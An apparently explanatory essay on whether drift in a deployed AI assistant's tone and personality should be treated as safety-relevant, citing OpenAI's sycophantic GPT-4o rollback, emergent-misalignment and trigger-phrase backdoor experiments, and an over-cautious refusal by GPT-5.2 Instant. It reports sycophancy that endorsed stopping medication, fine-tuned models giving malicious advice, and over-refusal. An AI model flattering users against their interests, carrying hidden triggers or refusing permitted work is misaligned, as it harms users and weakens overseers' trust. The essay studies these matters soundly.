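# Whether tone and personality drift in deployed AI assistants should be treated as safety-relevant

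## Tone, personality, values and drift in a deployed assistant

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are text-generating programs that developers train to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. An assistant's tone can change for many reasons. A developer's update can make it chattier or drier. A business that adapts the model for its customers may give it a house style, and a user can pick a sarcastic voice from a menu. The tone can also shift over a long conversation without anyone choosing it.

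Developers have procedures for changes that affect safety. If tests showed that a new version could help someone build a bioweapon, the developer would be expected to hold it back. People disagree about whether those procedures should ever cover a change in how the assistant sounds. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's manner and conduct change together, which is an empirical question. Some of it arises because people use the words "tone", "personality" and "safety" loosely.

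### Tone, values and personality

Tone is how an answer sounds (its warmth, formality, humour, swearing and length), as distinct from what it asserts or agrees to do. Suppose a user writes that they feel fine and have decided to stop taking their blood pressure tablets, and asks if that is sensible. Here are four possible answers.

| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping | "No. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so feeling fine tells you little. Ask your doctor first." | "I'm so glad you're feeling well! I'd hold off on stopping, though. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so do ask your doctor first." |
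| Endorses stopping | "Yes. If you feel fine, you no longer need them. Here is a message cancelling your repeat prescription." | "I'm so glad you're feeling well! You know your body best, so stopping sounds like a great decision." |

The two answers in the top row differ only in tone. Within each column, the tone stays the same but the lower answer gives the opposite advice. In the plain column, the assistant also acts on the bad advice by drafting the cancellation.

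Both answers in the bottom row are sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. It does not require warmth, and the curt "Yes" serves the user just as badly without any flattery. OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the Spec, the assistant may empathise with the reasons for a user's opinion but should not change its stance solely to agree. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved and rejected answers both praise the poem warmly, but OpenAI rejects the second because it never mentions the missing pattern.

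A model's values are the tendencies that determine what it does when aims conflict, such as telling the truth and pleasing the user. The term implies nothing about inner experience; observers judge values by behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" for nearly the same thing: a model's stable tendencies to refuse dangerous requests, to accept correction or shutdown, and to pass up chances to expand its own access. Kaplan adds that asking the model about its disposition doesn't help, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the self-description.

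OpenAI formally distinguishes tone from values. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are defaults a user can shift just by how they write, so a user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The division is not perfectly clean, since the Spec's chapter on style puts "Be warm" at the looser level but "Be rationally optimistic", which includes not sugar-coating things, at the firmer one.

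Personality (or persona) is a recognisable pattern of tone and behaviour that a model shows across many tasks. The term overlaps with both tone and values, and companies use it differently. OpenAI, on its help page for ChatGPT's personality settings, defines a personality as a style and tone, and says that changing it does not change the safety rules ChatGPT follows. Anthropic's published guidance on Claude's character expresses the hope for one character that combines warmth and playful wit with a deep commitment to honesty and ethics. Anthropic wants that character and those values to stay fundamentally stable from creative writing to difficult emotional conversations.

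Even the narrower usage covers more than manner. OpenAI illustrates its settings by answering the same prompts in seven styles. One prompt comes from somebody who sent a message an hour ago, knows the recipient has seen it, and wonders if they are overthinking the silence. In the Professional style, the assistant says they probably are, while in the Efficient style it says nobody can conclude anything without more data. The example is meant to show a difference in manner, but what the assistant asserts also differs slightly. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers who build on its models, contains a similar mixture. It recommends limiting personalities to how an agent responds and leaving out what it must do, yet one of its four sample personalities, "Fact-Based", includes an instruction not to agree with claims that conflict with evidence, which is an instruction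 about values by the definitions above.

### Where an assistant's tone comes from

Some influences on tone alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. Others alter only the text the model receives.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changes a model's weights to produce a ChatGPT update. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a very large body of text. It then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model learns the style of those answers as well as their content. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring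 ones less likely.

OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Tone and values are most easily confused in the last signal, because a thumbs-up looks the same whether the user is rewarding a friendly phrase or an agreeable falsehood. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

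Businesses that use a model can also change its weights. Several developers let them fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, such as past customer support conversations, so that it learns the company's subject matter and adopts its voice.

The remaining influences leave the weights alone:

- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or customer places before the user's conversation. On 22 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, more conversational by editing this text.
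- A personality setting is a ready-made tone that a user or customer can select. ChatGPT's menu offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical besides the default, and a new choice applies at once to existing conversations. Choosing from the menu retrains nothing, although a developer may have trained the model beforehand to perform a given style well, in which case the weights carry part of it.
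- The conversation so far, together with any saved memories and the user's own custom instructions, can reinforce the selected tone or mute it. A stored preference for serious answers may override a playful setting.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of change differ in reach. If a system prompt makes an assistant too flippant, deleting the responsible sentence removes the cause. New weights are used in every answer, and as Kaplan puts it, a change in parameters can change behaviour anywhere, well outside the task that motivated the update. Changes to a system prompt can affect values too. A prompt that told the model to agree with whatever the user believes would immediately produce the bottom row of the table.

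### Drift and intended change

Drift is an unintended change in tone, personality or values, so deliberate changes in tone are not drift. During 2026, besides the January edit, OpenAI announced updates to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" (February), to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" from GPT-5.3 Instant (March), and to make GPT-5.5 Instant less long-winded and use fewer bullet points (May). A monitor that flagged every change in tone would have flagged all of these deliberate updates.

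One update can contain both an intended change and drift. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of its answers. The company withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI meant to change length, which is a matter of tone, but did not expect the extra flags. It did not explain what the flagged content was, so the case shows only that a stylistic update can have side effects. It therefore makes more sense to judge whether the change in each trait was intended than to classify whole updates as intended or unintended.

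Drift can occur in three places, and the o4-mini case is an example of one of them, drift between versions. Outsiders may find this drift hard to see because providers often update models under unchanged names. A business that requests the same model in March and in May may be using two different ones. Models answer differently each time, so before comparing versions, Kaplan compares two samples from one unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is only noise.

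When a customer fine-tunes a model, drift is any other change that comes with the one the customer wanted. A clinic that fine-tunes a model for triage will presumably check how well it triages. The clinic has less reason to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in other fields, though Kaplan cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

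A model's weights stay fixed within a single conversation, so any drift has to come from the accumulated text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as a gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, more cautiously define it as a change in the observable register of the answers relative to a matched comparison, without assuming that the model has a lasting self that could change. They took a real session of 1,242 turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copied it at up to 12 points, and put a short off-task question to each copy. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A model that would normally disclaim having preferences might, after hours of debugging, name Python as its favourite language.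 Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured, which fits poorly with the description of drift as gradual.

Drift also varies with the kind of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activity, found slight drift in coding and writing conversations and the strongest drift in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This seems to conflict with the Claude Code result, but Ding and colleagues scored answers rather than internal activity. They also note that earlier studies of persona stability mostly used scripted chats of tens of turns.

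Models can also drift back towards their default tone. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be sarcastic became less adversarial over 100 turns, and models instructed to be cold became warmer. What counts as drift depends on whose intention the behaviour is measured against. A customer who had asked for a cold assistant would be right to call this change drift, even though the model was returning to the manner its developer gave it.

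### What "safety-relevant" asks of a developer

Calling a change safety-relevant means little until somebody specifies what a developer should do about it. The possible responses come in three strengths.

The weakest option is to record the change, which doesn't require delaying anything. The developer measures it, notes which version or setting it appeared in, and tells users if they would want to know.

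A stronger response is to have a change in tone trigger safety tests that would not otherwise have run at that point, such as tests for sycophancy, accuracy when the user is confidently wrong, or refusal of dangerous requests. The test results, rather than the change in tone itself, then determine whether the release goes ahead.

The strongest response is to let the change block a release, or take a version out of service, until the developer has resolved it. Such a change is usually called "launch-blocking". By OpenAI's account, the tests that could block a ChatGPT launch in early 2025 mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. After an update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, the company said that personality and other behavioural issues should also block launches, even if the only evidence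 was testers' impressions. This is a strong commitment, but "personality" is a vague term that could cover both a model that endorses a user's delusions and one that uses too many emoji.

Of the three responses, recording is practical for every change, while testing takes money and time, and blocking an update withholds whatever else it improved. Someone can therefore consistently want all changes of tone recorded, some of them tested and very few blocked. Much of the disagreement over whether tone is a safety matter comes from people having different responses in mind. The scheme fits drift within a conversation less well, because there is no release to block once the conversation has begun. A developer can instead test long conversations before launch or intervene during one. Ding and colleagues restored the original register in nearly all the models they measured by inserting a single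 short exchange.

How developers should respond to a change of tone depends heavily on style-to-value coupling, the extent to which changing a model's tone also changes its values. Researchers can measure this, for instance by training a model to sound warmer and checking whether it then makes more errors. On the warning view, the coupling is strong enough that an unexplained change of tone is evidence of changed values and should at least trigger tests. On the cosmetic view, most changes of tone don't affect conduct, so developers should record them but test or block only changes in what a model asserts or does. On the direct-harm view, tone can hurt users whether or not values change, for example by drawing a lonely person into relying on the assistant, so a developer may have grounds to block a change in tone alone.

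## The case for treating a change of tone as a warning

On the warning view, an unexplained change of tone is evidence of a possible problem, whether or not tone matters in itself. The three arguments for this view concern how models learn, what developers' tests leave out, and the consequences of being wrong.

### A shared cause for manner and conduct

The argument from how models learn has three premises:

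- A language model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and in those characters manner and conduct tend to go together.
- Later training turns the model into an assistant mostly by changing which character it plays, rather than by adjusting its habits one at a time.
- A change of character usually shows in the character's manner, and manner seldom changes much for other reasons.

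If all three premises hold, a change in manner is evidence of a change in character, and therefore in values. The last premise is not true in general, because a new system prompt or personality setting changes an assistant's manner immediately. Mannerisms can also spread by accident, as goblin metaphors did in OpenAI's models (a later section covers this case). The argument is much more plausible if it covers only changes that nobody intended and nobody can explain.

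*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the account of training behind the first two premises. A model is first trained to predict how documents continue. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David for a reference and that David secretly wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants and how he would behave. After enough training, it can imitate a vast range of people, fictional characters and machines. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the Assistant is one more character, and the dialogues refine it.

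Each training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give this answer to this question, and they predict that training on the answer will make the Assistant more like that character in general. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Of their evidence, this comes closest to showing that a harmless change of wording can alter a model's answers on other subjects. But the new answer was outdated rather than malicious, so the experiment links wording to a model's apparent beliefs and doesn't show an effect on its values.

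Marks and colleagues also predict that training an assistant's manner could affect its values. A developer might train an assistant to show as little emotion as possible because users find displays of emotion off-putting. Marks and colleagues worry that the model would infer a character who has feelings and hides them, and that such a character might be deceptive in other ways. On their evidence, this is still a conjecture. They are also unsure how fully their account explains what assistants do.

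### The emergent misalignment experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's conduct broadly. It uses the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer in the training set was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a separate copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned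 answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. One answer advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

The comparison models are more informative than the headline rate. Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure code in the same format, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the same way. Since the insecure code was identical whether or not it was requested, they hypothesise that the intent implied by the examples made the difference. This fits the persona account well, because someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request is only being helpful.

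In a third comparison, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but showed no broad malice. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones, so a developer who reran only the usual refusal tests could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The training examples taught harmful content rather than tone, and bare code has hardly any tone to learn. So the experiment shows that training a model's conduct in one narrow area can change its conduct in many others, but the case for treating tone as a warning depends on a link between manner and conduct. If anything, the secure-code comparison counts slightly against a simple version of that link, because the model's answers to these questions stayed harmless after training on thousands of harmless examples. The result also doesn't show whether someone chatting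 with the insecure-code model would have noticed a change of manner in the 80% of answers that were not misaligned, and a tone monitor would depend on such a change.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, came closer to training on character itself. They generated answers to the same ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an "evil", a "sycophantic" or a "hallucinatory" character, then fine-tuned two small open models on the answers. Training on the evil character produced much stronger misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The evil training barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. Each trait also carried over from the subject used in training to other subjects. This supports the idea that models pick up a character as a unit. But the evil answers were still harmful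 in content, and sycophantic answers differ from honest ones in what they endorse as well as in how they sound.

The finding on incorrect advice also conflicts with several studies, cited by Betley and colleagues, in which bad medical, financial or legal advice caused broad misalignment at rates of up to 40%. Su and colleagues counted as misalignment only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The difference may come from that stricter definition or from their choice of models. Until someone resolves this conflict, I wouldn't put much weight on the claim that character matters more than content.

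Another of their experiments complicates the warning view. They trained models on 500 examples with a short trigger phrase before a malicious answer and 500 with a normal answer and no trigger. Without the trigger, the models showed malice at close to the usual level. A model can therefore learn bad conduct that doesn't show in its everyday manner, so an unchanged tone is not much reassurance.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a rival explanation of emergent misalignment, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, whether or not it also moves the Assistant towards a darker one. They asked models from four families to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times per item. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale in 73% of answers,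 up from 19%. Each persona's repeated answers to the same question also became less stable, with the measure of consistency falling by 75% on average across the families. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play a toxic character, their ratings for care and fairness dropped. The insecure-code models' ratings stayed high, so these models don't seem to have simply adopted a villain's role.

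The two accounts can both be partly true, but they point to different warning signs. If training selects a new character, the developer should look for a consistent new manner. If the characters are blurring together, manner would vary more from one answer to the next, and it would be harder to infer conduct from it because traits would no longer reliably occur together. Instability is also a poor warning sign by itself. When Costa and Vicente trained models on secure code, consistency fell by 60% on average, and GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%.

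### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

Someone who doubts all of this could still take changes of tone seriously, because formal tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to look for. People who talk with a model at length can notice that something has changed before they can name it, and sometimes the change is in the model's conduct. Their unease about tone can therefore point to problems that the tests miss. The main evidence for this argument is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

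The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, saved memories and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how engineers then produced many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested them on a portion of users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Its results were also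 generally good on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, but none of the company's deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", staff who know the intended behaviour well tested the model by hand. Some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these subjective impressions against quantitative results that were all favourable, and chose to launch the update.

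The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, and some of the answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

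Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. That account supports the argument, because the testers noticed a change of tone that reflected a change of values nobody had measured. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, some staff had already identified the problem in conduct, and the episode is mainly a case of OpenAI trusting metrics over people who were correct. Both accounts could be true of different testers.

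I think the case shows that experienced testers can notice problems that don't show up in good scores, but not how reliably they do so. The update became famous because it went wrong. To judge how well testers' unease predicts problems, we would also need to know how often they have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. GG was ChatGPT's default again through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for all of the crises, and case reports can't establish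 how many would have happened anyway. But the cases do indicate how serious the harm may be when a sycophantic model stays in service.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Besides promising to let personality problems block a launch, OpenAI said after the rollback that it would explicitly approve each new model's behaviour and add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify the company's corrective actions. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, have since made a partial check possible.

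OpenAI at first kept its promise about sycophancy tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. The measurements on real traffic are more convincing, because a model trained against a score may learn to satisfy the scorer without improving in general. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

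OpenAI then extended its testing to related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an update launched on 3 October 2025, introduced test sets for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health conversations.

The later record is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy or personality, although OpenAI deliberately changed the model's style. The company may well have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result. The card does report results from simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The share of acceptable answers on emotional reliance fell from 0.995 to 0.963, which OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. A review during trials with real users found no increase in undesirable responses.

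OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. This is a stronger commitment to testing behaviour before release than anything OpenAI described in early 2025. But OpenAI introduced these tests as part of its response to the model's hacking ability and autonomy, so they are weak evidence about personality.

OpenAI has kept its promise to measure sycophancy at least once, and has continued to test for some of the harms it can cause. There is much less evidence that it has kept its promise to block launches. The GPT-5 results don't include a pass mark, so readers can't tell what score would have stopped the release. The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked the model's personality even though users loved it. The June 2025 withdrawal of an o4-mini update isn't such a case, because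 automated content flags prompted it and the model was already in use.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company under that pressure will find it easier to publish a sycophancy score than to hold back a popular model because a few experts think it sounds wrong.

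### Unequal costs

The remaining argument is that a needless test costs much less than a missed change in values, so a developer should test even when a change of tone is probably harmless. Let *p* be the probability that an unexplained change of tone comes with a harmful change in values. Let *d* be the probability that the extra tests would find the change and lead the developer to fix it, *L* the harm this would prevent, and *C* the cost of the tests, including any delay. Testing is worthwhile when

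*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of running the tests, and that the tests would catch half of all harmful changes. Testing is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%. Someone who thinks 19 out of 20 unexplained changes of tone are cosmetic puts *p* at 5%, and so should still want the tests.

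This is a good argument, but it holds only under certain conditions.

The tests have to be able to find the fault. If *d* is close to zero, testing isn't worthwhile, whatever the difference in costs. If an alarm about tone had led OpenAI to rerun its existing tests in April 2025, that would have achieved nothing, because the model had already done well on them. OpenAI needed a new test for sycophancy. Similarly, the insecure-code models would probably have passed refusal tests. So a policy of testing after a change of tone has to specify tests for the kinds of conduct that the change might indicate.

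A change of tone also has to be evidence of a harmful change. If harmful changes were just as common in updates that left the tone the same, the inequality would justify testing every update and would give tone no special role. The argument from costs therefore depends on either the shared-cause argument or the blind-spot argument to show that *p* is higher after a change of tone. A later section calculates how many false alarms a developer would have to accept.

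The tests must take little effort relative to the harm, which is probably the easiest condition for a large developer to meet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to simulate a release in advance. The company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and used an automatic grader to label the results for disallowed content. The method forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. For the model already in service, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI could presumably use the same method to test for sycophancy. It would still miss some harms, because the earlier turns come from the old model, and a new model might take a long conversation in a different direction.

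If a test is this easy to run, though, the developer might as well run it on every release rather than wait for someone to notice a change of tone. The warning would then be most useful in cases that routine testing doesn't cover. It could prompt the developer to run tests that take too many resources to run every time, or to design a new one. It could also alert a business when its provider has updated a model without changing its name.

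The inequality supports testing but gives little support for blocking, which has a much larger *C*. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back only as far as GG, which was also sycophantic, because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. A developer who blocked every update that sounded odd would repeatedly give up improvements like these, often with no safety benefit. An unexplained change of tone can justify delaying an update long enough to run the right tests, but seldom justifies more.

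## The case that most changes of tone are cosmetic

Someone can accept the reasoning about costs and still deny that tone deserves special attention. Developers often change an assistant's voice for ordinary product reasons, and they can test its values without relying on its voice. On the cosmetic view, a safety process built around tone would therefore produce mostly false alarms. Tone and values could still be related on this view, as long as a change of tone alone is seldom much evidence about values.

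Even people whose work depends on separating tone from content don't claim that the two are independent. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has written a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes closest when he defines character training, the part of a model's later training that gives it a personality. His February 2025 essay in Interconnects, *Character training*, describes it as crafting traits "in the manner of its response, rather than the content". But he adds that nobody knows what trade-offs character training involves, or quite how to study it. *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of his textbook, RLHF Book, explains that AI companies use it to make small changes to a personality over time, and that benchmarks often struggle to measure these changes. Flat benchmark scores after a personality update are therefore weak evidence that nothing else changed.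 In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) expects the subject to become a fundamental area of study as models grow more persuasive.

OpenAI similarly lets users adjust tone more freely than truthfulness, but this describes how the model should behave. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. Experiments provide better evidence that tone and truthfulness are separable. Researchers have trained models to be colder without making them less accurate, as a later section describes.

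### Changes made on purpose

Between late January and late May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's default model. Businesses can rewrite their system prompts, and users can change their settings. When an assistant sounds different, the difference is therefore most likely the result of a decision, and a decision to use fewer bullet points, for example, isn't evidence about whether the assistant is honest.

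This is a good argument against a monitor that flags every change. It is weaker against treating only unexplained changes as a warning, because a developer knows which changes it intended and can ignore them. Outsiders often can't do this. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, deliberate changes look unexplained to a business that uses it, so most of the business's alarms would be false. Clear release notes would prevent many of them.

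An update meant to change tone can change other things too, as OpenAI found with the o4-mini update it withdrew in June 2025. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-5.2 Instant in March 2026 is more informative because the company published answers from the old and new models as well as safety scores.

### The "cringe" tone of GPT-5.2 Instant

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, tended to soothe people who weren't upset, telling them to take a breath or stop spiralling. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users complained on Reddit that they felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI did not explain the cause. Its February update, meant to make the model's tone more measured, evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

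On 3 March, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5.3 Instant. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company acknowledged that the older model could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about what users felt or intended. In one of its comparisons, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model began by assuring the user that they weren't broken. The newer one dropped that line but still offered a less presumptuous reassurance, saying that the trouble wasn't usually something wrong with the person and later calling it "Not a personal failure." This is close to a pure change of manner, and if the whole update had been like this, the cosmetic view would describe it well.

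Another comparison is harder to call cosmetic. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant offers to explain the physics but declines to calculate how to hit a real target at long range. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees at once, asks for the bow's draw weight and the distance, and offers to work out the launch angle. OpenAI presents the difference mainly as the removal of a long preamble. The company may well be right that the old refusal was unnecessary, but dropping it changed what the model agrees to do as well as its tone. Some of the "preachy" manner that users disliked came from the refusals themselves.

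On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the update also reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it couldn't.

In OpenAI's safety tests, the new model did slightly worse on average than the one it replaced, but the results varied by category. The company gave each model prompts chosen to be difficult and measured the share of answers that stayed within its policies. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from 0.832 to 0.921, so the failure rate more than halved. The score for sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866, and the score for self-harm fell from 0.923 to 0.895. Scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour also fell, though OpenAI said those declines had low statistical significance.

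OpenAI found changes in the model's behavior as well as its tone, but nobody showed that one caused the other. The company changed several things at once, and a less hesitant model might both sound less preachy and refuse less often. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have had to retrain the old model to change only its tone, then repeat the tests.

### Testing values directly

A defender of the cosmetic view can point out that it took tests to reveal that ChatGPT's answers had improved on one kind of illicit request and worsened on sexual content. A user who noticed only that it had stopped telling them to breathe could not have guessed either change. If a developer can measure conduct directly, it has little reason to infer conduct from tone, because once tests have accurately measured a tendency, the model's tone adds no further information about it.

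Developers now have many tests of model behavior that don't require anyone to judge how a model sounds. Alongside its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released a set of scenarios meant to check as many of the Spec's statements as possible, using a few representative examples. Companies have also tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation, support for misuse and other tendencies.

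The reply is that a direct test covers only what somebody thought to test, as OpenAI found when it missed its model's sycophancy. Bowman and colleagues examined a chosen set of tendencies in simulated settings, and OpenAI now admits that some situations appear only when very large numbers of people use a model. Tone can still add information about what the tests leave out.

A change of tone can also help a developer decide what to test. A reviewer who knew that GPT-5.3 Instant had become less preachy would have had an obvious reason to check its refusals, even without being able to predict the results. People who think most changes of tone are cosmetic have no good reason to object to this use, since it doesn't replace testing.

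However, testing does not have to start from a list of known faults. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examines which values Claude expresses when people ask questions with no single right answer, such as whether to take a new job. Such studies could reveal a shift that nobody had anticipated. If they became routine, there would be less need to rely on tone to detect problems that other tests miss.

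### The swearing reports of August 2026

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (20 August 2026), Graham Barlow, an editor who covers AI, described a casual chat with ChatGPT about an animated series. Barlow had used phrases like "God damn", but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word, to stress how awful a character had been. Barlow's colleagues had noticed similar behaviour. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, gives further examples, including a recipe with an expletive in the measurement of sliced green onions.

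Barlow suspected that ChatGPT's swearing came from the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week. Under the Spec, the model should avoid swearing by default, but this is only a guideline, which context alone can override. OpenAI gives the example of a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which implies that swearing is welcome. On this theory, ChatGPT had treated Barlow's informal chat as a similar cue.

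The Spec probably explains why OpenAI might tolerate the swearing, but not why it increased in August, because the February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already contained both the guideline and the pirate example. The company's notes on the August 2026 revision mention teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits. They don't mention swearing, though they do refer to "a few other small changes".

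The timing fits a change of model better. On 6 August, GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users, and paying users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Some users thought instead that ChatGPT was copying them. One told Business Insider that it had started mirroring her own "profanity-laced style". A new model that copied users' language more readily would explain both the timing and the differences between users, but this is a guess. OpenAI declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether the swearing was drift or something the company intended.

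Neither article reports a change in the model's values or describes a test for one. OpenAI had run safety tests on the new models as part of their launch, not in response to the swearing. Those tests covered subjects such as disallowed content and mental health, and included a dedicated set for users under 18. The episode therefore supports the cosmetic view as a plausible example of a harmless change, but it doesn't prove that the change was harmless.

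### Alarms that are usually wrong

If OpenAI had opened a safety investigation into the swearing and into each style change it made earlier in the year, and nearly all the investigations had found nothing, staff would probably have started closing them quickly. Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which nurses who hear monitors beep needlessly all day become slower to respond when a patient needs help.

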